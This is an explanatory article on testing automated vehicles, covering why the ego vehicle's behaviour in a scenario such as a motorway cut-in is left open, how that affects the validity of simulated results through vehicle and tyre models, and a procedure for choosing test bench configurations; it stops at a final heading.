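# Open behaviour in automated-vehicle tests and the validity of test results

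## What does a test of an automated vehicle fix in advance, and what does it leave open?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can do all the driving for at least part of a journey. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving systems into levels. At levels 1 and 2, the system assists a human driver, who must keep watching the road. From level 3 upwards, the system drives, although at level 3 a human must still be ready to take over on request. Before such a vehicle goes on sale, its manufacturer must produce evidence that it drives safely. Much of that evidence comes from tests in which engineers set up a traffic situation, on a track or in a simulation, and record what the vehicle does.

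In *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021) work through a typical example, a cut-in on a motorway. The vehicle under test, called the ego vehicle, drives at 120 km/h. A second car drives at 130 km/h in the next lane. At the start, its rear bumper is 3 m behind the ego vehicle's front bumper, so the two cars are partly side by side. The faster car draws ahead and begins to move into the ego vehicle's lane when its rear bumper is 20 m in front of the ego vehicle. If both cars hold their speed, it reaches that point after about eight seconds. The test case specifies all of this, along with the road and a condition for passing. To pass, the ego vehicle must avoid any collision, which means its distance to every other object must stay above 0 m throughout.

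The test's author does not specify the path the ego vehicle takes once the other car moves over. The ego vehicle might ease off and let the gap grow, brake hard, or move into the lane that the other car has just left, and any of these could pass. The vehicle's software determines the path during the run, and the testers know it for certain only afterwards, which is why Steimle and colleagues speak of the vehicle's open behaviour. The testers do expect a particular behaviour, but the vehicle may depart from it. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer point out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) that ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, requires every test case specification to include the expected behaviour and its acceptable variations.

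### Scenes, scenarios and test cases

For years, engineers used terms such as "scene" and "scenario" rather loosely. An early definition of "scene" borrowed from the theatre, so a single scene could last as long as an overtaking manoeuvre. In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues objected that it is hard to say when such a manoeuvre ends and the next scene should begin. They defined a scene as a snapshot of the road and everything fixed in place around it, the objects that move or could move, the state and abilities of each actor, and the relations among all of these. A scenario is a sequence of such scenes over time, with the actions and events that link them. In the cut-in, the initial scene has two cars almost level with each other, the gap reaching 20 m is an event, and the lane change is an action.

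*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) builds a larger vocabulary on these definitions. It retains the option to specify either an actor's actions or goals from which the actions follow, which suits automated vehicles well. The cut-in uses both, since the other car follows scripted actions while the ego vehicle presumably has the goals of maintaining a speed and avoiding collisions.

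A test case consists of a concrete scenario, which has exact values, and at least one criterion for judging the outcome. The taxonomy keeps the criterion separate from the scenario, though some engineers would include it. Keeping them separate lets engineers use the same cut-in in several test cases, such as one that forbids a collision and another that limits how hard the car may brake.

The test object is the part under test, and it can be much smaller than the ego vehicle. In the cut-in test, it is a single electronic control unit running the software of a "highway chauffeur", a level 3 system for motorways, so the testers have to supply the rest of the car.

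How precisely an author describes a scenario depends on the stage of development. Menzel and colleagues noticed that different stages make contradictory demands. Experts who look for hazards at the beginning need plain language. Engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of values, and a test needs exact numbers, or nobody can repeat it. Hence their proposal of three levels, here with the cut-in as the example:

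- **Functional scenario:** a description in words. On a two-lane motorway, a faster car overtakes the ego vehicle and cuts in ahead of it.
- **Logical scenario:** parameters with ranges, for instance an ego speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a cut-in gap of 10 to 50 m (invented figures, for illustration). The author may add probability distributions or correlations between parameters.
- **Concrete scenario:** one value for every parameter, as in the test above.

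Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, describe a logical scenario by parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$, each with a range $V_i$ of real numbers. Together the ranges span a space $V = V_1 \times \dots \times V_n$, and choosing one point in $V$ gives a concrete scenario. If the parameters are the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's speed, the starting gap and the gap at the cut-in, the point for this test is $(120, 130, -3, 20)$.

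A concrete scenario specifies one value for every parameter its author chose, but the ego vehicle's path is not one of those parameters. After a run, the log also contains the path. Engineers also use "concrete scenario" for a course of events they have extracted from recorded data. The term can therefore refer to the setup before a run or the recorded course after it, and it is worth checking which is meant when someone claims that a concrete scenario leaves nothing open.

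### Test benches

A test bench is the equipment that runs a test case. On a software-in-the-loop bench, the driving software runs on a development computer, and simulation models stand in for the sensors, the car's motion, the road and the traffic. A hardware-in-the-loop bench connects the real control unit to simulated surroundings. A test vehicle is a real car, and tests that involve a staged manoeuvre, such as a cut-in, usually take place on a proving ground.

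Engineers call equipment emulated, rather than real or simulated, when it is a physical stand-in, such as an inflatable car that gives a radar something to detect. The test vehicle in the cut-in example is also partly emulated. The new car does not exist yet, so its control unit is installed in an older model with pre-production sensors. The three benches in the example compare as follows.

| | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Test vehicle |
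|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | On a development computer | On the real control unit | On the real control unit |
| Sensors | Simulated | Simulated | Emulated (pre-production) |
| Motion of the ego vehicle | Simulated | Simulated | Emulated (older model) |
| Road and other car | Simulated | Simulated | Real |

Testers cannot use the software-in-the-loop bench for this test because they cannot plug a control unit into it. They can use the hardware-in-the-loop bench, but they have to choose between two models of how the car moves. The single-track model merges the two wheels of each axle into one, and the more detailed double-track model keeps them separate. The chosen model, together with all the other real, emulated and simulated elements and their parameter values, makes up the test bench configuration. Two engineers can run the same test case on the same bench with different configurations,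 and one may get a usable result while the other does not.

Tests also differ in whether the vehicle's actions have consequences. In a closed loop the bench computes a scene, the test object responds, and the bench uses the response to compute the next scene, so the vehicle's actions change what it meets next. In an open loop the bench ignores the response, as when engineers play a recorded drive to a piece of perception software. (The "open" in "open loop" has nothing to do with open behaviour, which in fact causes trouble mainly in closed loops.)

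### Why engineers test by scenario

Manufacturers have traditionally tested driver assistance by driving a great many kilometres on test grounds and public roads and looking at what goes wrong. Menzel and colleagues consider this economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation, and Neurohr and colleagues call it infeasible from level 3 on.

Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash in every $N$ miles on average. A fleet with the same rate would cover a distance $d$ without a fatal crash with probability $e^{-d/N}$, which falls to 5% only when $d$ is about $3N$. A fleet therefore needs to drive about $3N$ miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse than that of human drivers. In the United States, $N$ is roughly 100 million miles, so the fleet would need about 300 million. A company can accumulate such distances once its vehicles are in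 service, but the evidence is needed before then, and a major software change means that safety has to be shown again.

Testing by scenario replaces most of those miles with situations that engineers select, but the number of possible test cases can still be very large. Steimle and colleagues, in their paper on the cut-in, cite a calculation by Amersbach that gave $10^{31}$ possible test cases for one set of scenarios, and $1.2 \times 10^{8}$ after using a method to reduce their number. They warn that both figures rest on many assumptions. At thirty seconds per test case, even the smaller number would take more than a century of uninterrupted driving. Simulation is the obvious alternative because it can run faster than real time and before any prototype exists, engineers can reuse the models, and a failed test injures nobody.

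### Emergency braking and automated driving

Tests of driver-assistance systems leave much less open. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, describes such tests in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). A laboratory drives a car towards a target, such as a dummy vehicle standing in its lane, to see whether the car brakes by itself. A robot normally steers, and a robot or a driver holds the speed. The run is valid only if the car stays within narrow tolerances from the start until the system intervenes. On a straight approach, the car's speed must be between the set speed and 1 km/h above it, and the car must stay within 5 cm of its intended line. The car may turn at no more than 1° per second, and the steering wheel at no more than 15° per second.

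The test leaves the system's response open. The system may brake early or late, gently or hard, and a few cars also steer. But this open part is short, and the laboratory can locate its start in the data. For automatic braking, the engineers find the first point at which the deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then go back to where it first passed 1 m/s². The test ends when the car has stopped or slowed to the target's speed, when it touches the target, or when one of them has left the other's path. Euro NCAP has begun to fix slightly less in advance, with an optional variation in which a person drives normally without the steering robot or speed control.

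A system that is already driving has no such moment of intervention. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which control a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h for long periods without driver input. It also covers lane changes and the "evasive lane crossing", an emergency manoeuvre across a lane marking. Such a system chooses its own speed to suit the traffic and has to anticipate vehicles that cut in. In the cut-in test, it may well slow down before the other car reaches the lane marking, and arguably a good system should. The laboratory cannot have a robot hold the speed and steering until the cut-in begins, because controlling them is the system's job.

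The same contrast appears in simulation files. *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, a suite that implements many of the 2026 tests, has two interchangeable parts for the vehicle under test. One is a vehicle that follows a set path at the speeds in the protocol, and the other is a slot for an external vehicle, whose motion comes from a separate simulation.

In the braking test, a result is valid if the laboratory kept to its tolerances. Simulated results need a more careful term, because every simulation model deliberately leaves things out. Steimle and colleagues use "sufficiently valid", as the simulation researcher Balci recommends. They also cite Law, another simulation specialist, for the view that absolute validity is neither possible nor even desirable in a simulation model. A model is sufficiently valid if someone has judged it accurate enough for a stated purpose. The single-track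 model might be judged sufficiently valid for a test in which the car brakes in a straight line, but not for one in which it swerves. For the cut-in, testers have to choose the model before they know whether the ego vehicle will brake in a straight line or swerve.

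## Why can the vehicle's behaviour not be known before the run?

Engineers predict plenty of things that no test description mentions. Nobody writes down how far the ego vehicle's body will lean in a bend, and a competent engineer can work it out beforehand. So the ego vehicle's path in the cut-in is not open merely because the test description leaves it out. The claim that testers cannot know it for certain before the run needs an argument, which has three premises:

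1. Testers run the test to find out what the vehicle does.
2. What the vehicle does comes out of a loop in which software, vehicle and surroundings keep affecting one another.
3. No cheaper description of that loop reliably gives the same output.

If all three hold, testers can learn the course of events only by running the test. Steimle and colleagues write, slightly more cautiously, that the course "usually" cannot be predicted with certainty. The word "usually" allows for situations that leave a vehicle only one option. Where there are several, testers cannot be certain but can still make a good guess, and the expected course is such a guess.

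The first premise, that the vehicle's behaviour cannot be known before the run, is true almost by definition. *ADReFT* (2025), a paper on correcting a driving system's unsafe decisions, specifies only a start position and a destination for the ego vehicle in a scenario. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) treats a test as a stimulus $(q_0, s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$, where $q_0$ is the ego vehicle's initial state and $s_i$ is the state of the other road users at step $i$. The stimulus leaves out the ego vehicle's later states $q_1, \dots, q_n$ because they are the response that the test is meant to observe.

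The second premise concerns how that response comes about. At each step, the two sides move on together:

$$q_{i+1} = \pi_e(q_i, s_i), \qquad s_{i+1} = \pi_o(q_i, s_i)$$

Here $\pi_e$ stands for the ego vehicle and $\pi_o$ for all other road users. Each side's next state depends on the present state of both, so in general one cannot compute step 100 without first computing the 99 steps before it. Suppose that in the cut-in the ego vehicle slows slightly as the other car draws ahead. The gap then reaches 20 m sooner, the other car starts its lane change sooner, and the ego vehicle faces a situation that would not have arisen if it had held its speed. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a cut-in in denser traffic, where several nearby vehicles probably react as well.

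The steering software and the car form a smaller loop inside this one. Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* that the result depends on both, and that engineers cannot infer it from how a vehicle model responds to fixed commands.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A loop can be tedious to compute but still easy to predict. A thermostat is a loop, for example, and anyone can say roughly what temperature the room will settle at. For a vehicle, the obvious short cut is to predict that it will do what a sensible driver would do, given the speeds and distances. Li and colleagues in effect tried this on eight openly available driving systems.

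In their tests the ego vehicle approaches a point where its path meets that of a vehicle with priority, which arrives at the speed limit $v_l$ from a distance $x_a$. A third vehicle stands still at a distance $x_f$ beyond that point. The ego vehicle, at distance $x_e$ and speed $v_e$, can wait or go. Going is safe if

$$T(x_e, v_e) \le \frac{x_a}{v_l} \quad \text{and} \quad B\big(V(x_e, v_e)\big) \le x_f,$$

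where $T$ is the time it needs to reach the meeting point while accelerating, $V$ is its speed on arrival, and $B(v)$ is the distance it needs to stop from speed $v$. In other words, it must get there first and then be able to stop behind the standing vehicle. For a car whose acceleration and braking are known, these conditions give the distances at which a sensible driver would switch from waiting to going.

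All eight systems had failures around that switch, often because they went when they could not get there first. Transfuser had the highest rate, failing this way in 71.5% of the test cases at junctions with yield signs. A rarer kind of failure is a bigger problem for predicting behaviour. Five of the systems passed a hard test case and then failed an easier one in between 1.7% and 7.3% of test cases, depending on the system and the type of scenario. LMDrive, which uses a language model to drive, also behaved oddly. It merged successfully ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point, but when the researchers added a second car 10 m behind the first, it waited for both, although a vehicle merging ahead of the first car does not need to account for the second.

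In the systems Li and colleagues tested, the sensible action was a poor guide to what the vehicle did. These are research and open-source systems, and a commercial one may well be more regular. A vehicle with simple, published and verified decision rules would weaken the third premise considerably, and Li and colleagues would like developers to build vehicles more like that.

### The same scenario before and after the run

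*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) gives separate mathematical definitions for the two senses of "concrete scenario", the setup and the recorded course. The definitions show exactly what is missing before the run, when only the setup exists.

The recorded course is the simpler of the two. It is a map

$$C: T \to \mathcal{S}, \quad t \mapsto C(t),$$

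which assigns a scene to every moment in a stretch of time $T$. ($\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all scenes.) Given any time, $C$ returns where everything was.

The setup consists of a starting scene $S_0$, with the models of the actors left variable. A deterministic model is a rule $\varphi$ that takes a scene and a length of time and returns the scene that follows after that time. It has to satisfy two conditions:

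$$\varphi(0, S) = S, \qquad \varphi(t_2, \varphi(t_1, S)) = \varphi(t_1 + t_2, S)$$

A set $\Phi$ of several models that do not contradict one another can act as a single model. Running $\Phi$ from the starting scene $S_0$ gives the course $\alpha_{S_0}^{\Phi}(t) = \Phi(t, S_0)$. Before the run, the scenario is the family of all these courses, one for each possible $\Phi$.

Their example has a single actor, which starts at position $(-50, 100)$ with velocity $(10, -5)$ and moves for up to 20 seconds. If the model keeps the velocity constant, the actor is at $(-50 + 10t,\ 100 - 5t)$ at time $t$ and ends at $(150, 0)$. If the model instead brakes the actor steadily to a halt over the 20 seconds, the actor covers half the distance and ends at $(50, 50)$. Both cases have the same starting scene, including the actor's initial velocity.

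In the cut-in there are two models to choose, $\varphi_{\text{ego}}$ and $\varphi_{\text{other}}$. The test's author has fixed $S_0$ and has scripted the other car, which settles $\varphi_{\text{other}}$. What remains is still a family:

$$\left\{ \alpha_{S_0}^{\{\varphi_{\text{ego}},\, \varphi_{\text{other}}\}} : \varphi_{\text{ego}} \text{ any model of the ego vehicle} \right\}$$

All its members agree at time 0, and after that they can differ as much as one vehicle's driving differs from another's. The family shrinks to a single course $C$ only when someone fixes $\varphi_{\text{ego}}$ as well. (Declarative scenario languages, which state constraints instead of a starting scene, also describe many courses at once.)

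Before the run, testers cannot know which course the ego vehicle will take, even though its software already exists. If the software is deterministic, $\varphi_{\text{ego}}$ already has a definite value and exactly one course will follow, but nobody has $\varphi_{\text{ego}}$ written down as a formula like the one for constant velocity. Testers have a control unit and a car, or a model of a car, and they evaluate $\varphi_{\text{ego}}$ by running these.

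The second condition on a model requires that testers could stop a run halfway, restart from the scene at that moment, and see the same continuation. Driving software often has a memory, for instance of its last plan or of a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a van. A scene description could in principle include those memories, but if it omits them, the restarted run may go differently. Li and colleagues call the corresponding property "determinacy" and report that most of the eight systems lacked it. Testers who have seen a vehicle complete a manoeuvre from the beginning therefore cannot assume that it would complete it from the middle.

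### Where the uncertainty comes from

Testers may be unsure what the vehicle will do only because they do not know the software. They may work for an authority that has never seen the code. Even the developers may be unable to tell what a neural network with millions of parameters will decide. LMDrive's response to the second car could be perfectly repeatable and still have surprised people. Better information would reduce this kind of uncertainty.

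No amount of information makes real randomness predictable, and the software itself can be a source of it. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a path planner that generates candidate paths at random and keeps the one with the best score. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an example from outside driving. A system made by the lift company Orona uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that relies on random variation, to decide which lift answers which call. Although the simulator is deterministic, the same input can lead to different decisions.

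In other cases the vehicle's behaviour cannot be known before the run because the simulator is not deterministic. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) defines a deterministic process as one that always gives the same output for the same initial conditions and history of events. Game engines, on which many driving simulators run, seldom meet that definition. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, moves its pedestrians at random even when the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

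Some randomness is unintended. Sagmeister and colleagues found that identical simulations of their racing software gave different results, and traced this to two causes. The software's modules run in parallel, so their messages arrive at slightly different times in each run, and fixing the random seed does not prevent this. The solver inside the controller is also not deterministic.

The remaining reason is sensitivity, which can make behaviour unpredictable even when the software is simple, familiar and free of randomness. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) distinguishes inherently random algorithms from "brittle" ones, which can fail dramatically after a subtle change in their data. If a small difference in the input can change the manoeuvre, testers need to know the input very precisely to predict it, and they usually do not.

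### Braking or changing lanes

Steimle and colleagues illustrate open behaviour with a situation simpler than the cut-in. The ego vehicle follows another car in the right-hand lane of a motorway with two lanes in each direction. When the other car brakes, the ego vehicle can either brake or move into the left-hand lane.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the ego vehicle drives at $v_E = 120$ km/h and that the car ahead has slowed to $v_L = 80$ km/h and now holds that speed. The ego vehicle is closing in at 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s. If it stays in its lane, it has to lose all of that closing speed before the gap $d$ shrinks to some reserve $r$, say 10 m. The constant deceleration it needs is

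$$a = \frac{(v_E - v_L)^2}{2(d - r)}.$$

A gap of 50 m gives $11.1^2 / 80 \approx 1.54$ m/s², and a gap of 52 m gives $11.1^2 / 84 \approx 1.47$ m/s².

A hypothetical planner, the part of the software that selects manoeuvres, calculates $a$ once, as soon as the sensors have confirmed the other car's new speed. If $a$ is above 1.5 m/s² and the left-hand lane is free, as it is here, the vehicle changes lanes. Otherwise it brakes.

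| Gap | Ego vehicle's speed | Deceleration needed | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 120 km/h | 1.54 m/s² | Lane change |
| 52 m | 120 km/h | 1.47 m/s² | Braking |
| 52 m | 121 km/h | 1.54 m/s² | Lane change |

The planner switches manoeuvres at a gap of about 51.15 m. Its entire logic fits in one sentence and contains no randomness, yet a difference of two metres in the gap can produce a quite different drive. So can a difference of 1 km/h, which is the whole tolerance that Euro NCAP allows on a car's speed in its braking tests. An otherwise harmless delay between two software modules can also change the manoeuvre. The gap shrinks by 1.1 m every tenth of a second, so a planner that should have made its calculation at 52 m but makes it a tenth of a second late will change lanes.

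The situation is hardly more dangerous on one side of the switch than on the other. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades the task of following a vehicle ahead by the deceleration it demands, with a low-risk band from 0.26 to 1.91 m/s². Both 1.47 and 1.54 are well inside that band. The switch at 1.5 is peculiar to this planner, so testers who looked only at how risky the situation was would have no reason to expect it.

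### Could testers find out some other way?

Deterministic software does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs, so testers can run it beforehand on a simplified vehicle model. This gives them a much better expected course than guesswork. But they still have to run the software to find out what it does, and the model's inputs differ slightly from those in the real test.

How far a simulation departs from the real run depends on the vehicle model. Sagmeister and colleagues took a lap that an autonomous racing car had driven at Monza, at up to 267 km/h, and simulated it 30 times with each of several models. They then compared the simulated and real values of the car's largest sideways deviation from its intended path. Their detailed model was out by about 0.1 m on average, while the single-track model and the models with altered tyres were out by 0.3 to 0.4 m, an error of over 40%.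 A family car on a motorway is nowhere near a racing car's limits, but even a small error can matter if the vehicle is close to a switch. At a gap of 80 m the invented planner needs only 0.88 m/s², and no plausible modelling error will push that above the switch at 1.5 m/s², whereas at 51 m a very small error will. A preview with a simple model is therefore reliable when the vehicle is far from any switch, but testers who do not know where the switches are cannot tell whether it is.

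Replacing the whole simulator can change the test result as well as the vehicle's motion. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that drove the same road in three simulators, failing the test in two and passing in the third. The simulators also render the road differently, so the vehicle model may not be the cause. Still, a tester who had previewed the run in the third simulator would have expected a pass in the other two.

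A second suggestion is to rely on the previous version of the software, which developers have often put through the same test. This is also a sensible starting point for the expected course, since most updates are small. However, a small change to the software can cause a large change in the driving. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of methods for retesting robot software after a change, points out that traditional retesting relies on the effects of a change staying local, and that in autonomous systems they do not.

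Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found that versions of the same software can behave differently. They tested driving software in CARLA on a road where two parked cars left too little room to pass safely. One driving system, PlanT 2.0, had three checkpoints, which are saved states of a trained network. The first stopped in front of the obstruction in 3 of 12 runs, and the other two never stopped. The study also covered a warehouse robot in three simulated layouts. The released version of its software stopped at blocked gaps in one layout. Two versions with additional training got through more of the passable gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at any blocked ones. Someone predicting the new versions' behaviour from the old one's would have missed this change, which is the kind that is most important to detect in a test.

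Tools for comparing versions are designed on the assumption that such surprises happen. The method in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) searches for scenarios in which two versions of a system respond differently to the same change, such as a drop in visibility. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes how to build variants of a known failure, which engineers can rerun after an update to see whether the failure persists. Both methods require engineers to run the new version.

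The most radical suggestion is to prescribe the behaviour, so that nothing is open. Sagmeister and colleagues did something like this when they switched off the racing car's planner and fed the controller the target path recorded at Monza. This suited their study of the car's control, which required the controller to receive identical instructions in every run. Only the target path was fixed, however, and the path that the simulated car actually took still varied between runs. The same step would defeat the purpose of testing a highway chauffeur, because the system's job includes deciding whether to brake or change lanes, and a prescribed path removes that decision.

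A milder option is to arrange the surroundings so that only one manoeuvre makes sense. For example, a lorry in the left-hand lane would rule out a safe lane change. Li and colleagues favour tests that force a definite response, because a vehicle can pass an undemanding test by luck. If a car reaches a green light without having to change its speed, nobody can tell whether the light affected its behaviour. Forcing a response can be difficult, and Koopman and Wagner mention the "significant effort" needed to trick a robot into displaying a particular behaviour. It also makes one manoeuvre far more likely, but not certain. The vehicle might still pull out into the lorry, and the test has to leave it free to do so, or it could never reveal the fault. A test with the lorry also does not show what the vehicle does when the lane is free.

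### Giving probabilities

Testers who cannot say what will happen in the next run may still be able to say how often each manoeuvre will happen over many runs. Suppose that the invented planner's sensors measure the gap with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that everything else is exact. The probability of a lane change at a true gap of $d$ metres is then

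$$P(\text{lane change}) = F(51.15 - d),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This comes to 88% at 50 m, 20% at 52 m, and less than 0.01% at 55 m. Away from the switch, the prediction is as good as certain.

Neurohr and colleagues describe the general case. If a scenario's parameters vary at random and all the models are fixed, the result is a probability distribution over entire courses of events. This again requires all the models, so nobody can calculate the probabilities for a vehicle whose model is missing. For real driving software, testers have to estimate these probabilities from runs.

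Bulat and colleagues did so for the gap between the parked cars. They narrowed it in twelve steps, from 3.64 m to nothing, and ran each driving system three times at every width. They treated each run as a random draw, since even an identical command can produce two different outcomes. Where a system sometimes stopped and sometimes went, they fitted a curve for the probability that it would attempt the gap at width $x$:

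$$P_{\text{go}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (x - x^*)}}$$

The system goes half the time at the width $x^*$, and $\beta$ determines how sharp the switch is. For the system TFv6, $x^*$ was 2.82 m, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.06 m. Two other systems had no switch because they drove on at every width, even when the parked cars closed the road completely.

Such a curve describes one system in one layout. One system, SimLingo, needed the widest gap of all to pass between the parked cars without contact, but it managed the narrowest gap of all between a vending machine and street barriers.

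Such estimates also take many runs. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) looked for pairs of similar starting states on either side of a switch and repeated each pair ten times to see how often the difference reappeared. Ten runs are enough to expose an unstable result, but not to rule out a rare one. If a vehicle brakes in all ten independent runs, the true probability of a lane change could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, testers would need 299 runs without a lane change. Even if testers know the probability precisely, they cannot know what the vehicle will do in the next run. At a gap of 52 m, testers who prepare for braking will be wrong about one time in five.

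## How can an unexpected manoeuvre make a test result invalid?

Testers who expect the ego vehicle to brake may choose a vehicle model that is not accurate enough for a swerve. In *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024) define a model's validity domain as the set of operating conditions under which the model is sufficiently valid. For a model of how a car moves, accelerations are the most important of these conditions. One model might be sufficiently valid as long as the car's lateral (sideways) acceleration stays below 3 m/s².

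Some simulation researchers use the related term "validity frame", which goes back to the "experimental frames" that Zeigler introduced in the early 1980s. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023) adds "influencing factors", which are properties of the surroundings that lie outside the model's control but can affect its accuracy. A wet road would be one for a model of a car.

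Before a run, testers estimate the operating conditions that the test case will demand of each model. This estimate is the required validity domain, and it comes from the expected course. Let $D$ be a model's validity domain, $R$ the required validity domain, and $X$ the set of conditions that actually occur during the run. Testers choose a model for which $R \subseteq D$. If the vehicle behaves as they expected, then $X \subseteq R$, and so

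$$X \subseteq R \subseteq D.$$

The model stays inside its validity domain $D$ if $X$ lies within $R$ and $R$ lies within $D$. An unexpected manoeuvre puts some of $X$ outside $R$. Whether that part also lies outside $D$ depends on how far the chosen model's validity domain extends beyond $R$.

### Why simple vehicle models fail in hard cornering

A car turns because its tyres push sideways against the road. A tyre pushes sideways only when it points in a slightly different direction from its direction of travel. The angle between the two directions is the slip angle, $\alpha$. Vehicle models differ in how many wheels they have and how they relate the slip angle to the sideways force.

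The single-track model, with its one wheel per axle, is also known as the bicycle model. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, give its equations for sideways motion and turning, which in slightly simplified notation are

$$M(\dot V_y + V_x r) = F_f + F_r, \qquad I\,\dot r = l_f F_f - l_r F_r.$$

Here $M$ is the car's mass, $V_x$ and $V_y$ are its forward and sideways speeds, $r$ is its turning rate, and $I$ is its resistance to being turned. The front and rear tyre forces, $F_f$ and $F_r$, act at distances $l_f$ and $l_r$ from the centre of gravity. The expression in brackets is the lateral acceleration. The modelled car does not lean or pitch. A double-track model can also represent the shift of weight onto the outer wheels in a bend.

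The simplest tyre model is a straight line, $F = C_\alpha \alpha$, in which doubling the slip angle doubles the force. A real tyre behaves like this only at small angles. After that the force levels off, because friction can supply only so much. Engineers often describe the whole curve with Pacejka's "magic formula":

$$F = D_p \sin\big(C \arctan(B\alpha - E(B\alpha - \arctan B\alpha))\big),$$

where $D_p$ is the peak force and $B$, $C$ and $E$ determine the shape. Bou Ghosn and colleagues plot the formula with $B = 10$, $C = 2.2$, $D_p = 2{,}500$ N and $E = 1$. With those values and a slip angle of 0.02 radians, or about 1°, the magic formula gives a force of 1,039 N, and the straight line that matches it at very small angles gives 1,100 N. At 0.05 radians the figures are 2,041 N and 2,750 N. At 0.1 radians, still less than 6°, they are 2,486 N and 5,500 N, so the linear tyre has more than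 twice the grip of the realistic one.

Higher lateral acceleration requires more force and therefore larger slip angles, so the error rises with lateral acceleration. A simulated car with linear tyres has no limit of grip, so it corners harder the more it steers.

Bou Ghosn and colleagues measured the effect on an Audi A6, which they drove around Braunschweig and on a test track. They took 28 drives, about 45 minutes in total, and at every step of 0.02 seconds they fed the measured state into each model, computed the next state and compared it with the measurement. For the single-track model with linear tyres, the mean error in sideways speed was 0.020 m/s on drives that stayed below a lateral acceleration of 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) and 0.038 m/s on drives that went above it. With the magic formula, the single-track model's error rose from 0.013 to 0.019 m/s, and a four-wheel model's from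 0.012 to 0.018 m/s. The tyre model therefore mattered far more than the number of wheels. (These errors look tiny, but each is the error of a single step. A simulation never gets reset to measured values, so its errors can accumulate.)

The errors increase with acceleration, so the boundary of the validity domain depends on how much accuracy the test needs. Bou Ghosn and colleagues cite one earlier work that puts the limit for the single-track model with linear tyres at 0.4 g and another that puts it at 0.2 g. *Sensitivity Analysis for Vehicle Dynamics Models* (2020) takes 0.5 g as the critical value for its single-track model.

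A model's validity domain can also depend on the road surface. For an even simpler bicycle model, which leaves out tyre forces, Bou Ghosn and colleagues cite a limit of $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the road's friction coefficient. This limit is 4.9 m/s² on a dry road with $\mu = 1$ and 2.9 m/s² on a wet road with $\mu = 0.6$. A lane change at 3.5 m/s² would therefore be inside the model's validity domain on the dry road but outside it on the wet one.

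A limit on lateral acceleration may also not be enough to keep a simplified model accurate. Sagmeister and colleagues ran their simulated lap of Monza at lower and higher speeds and compared each simplified model with their detailed one. Towards the limit of grip, the differences rose steeply for most models. But slowing the lap down did not bring the single-track model closer to the detailed one, so at least for that racing car, low acceleration did not guarantee accuracy. Near the limit, reducing the tyres' grip by 10% had more than 18 times the effect of any simplification they tried. A detailed model with the wrong tyre values can therefore be less accurate than a simple model with the right ones.

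### Eight steps for choosing a test bench configuration

Steimle and colleagues stated the problem of unexpected manoeuvres while working on a more practical one, how to choose the right models for thousands of test cases. At the time, experts usually made this choice by hand, and afterwards checked it by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye. The proposed replacement is a procedure with eight steps:

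1. Testers find the test benches that can operate the test object.
2. They derive the required validity domains from the expected course of the test case, and use them to sort everything on those benches into sufficiently and insufficiently valid elements.
3. They combine the sufficiently valid elements into test bench configurations, taking account of side effects of the coupling, such as delays in data exchange.
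4. They give each configuration a cost value.
5. They select the configuration with the lowest cost value.
6. They run the test case.
7. They check, during the run or from recorded data, whether any element left its validity domain.
8. If one did, they adapt the required validity domain to the new expected course and go back to step 2.

Step 2 deliberately comes before step 4. An earlier method by Schuldt treated the quality of a simulation model as one item in the cost calculation, along with time and money, so a model's low cost could in principle make up for its inaccuracy. Steimle and colleagues object that validity has to be a precondition, so they compare costs only for configurations that have passed step 2. If none passes, the testers have to stop, because the procedure does not include building new models.

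### The cut-in, from the first choice to the rerun

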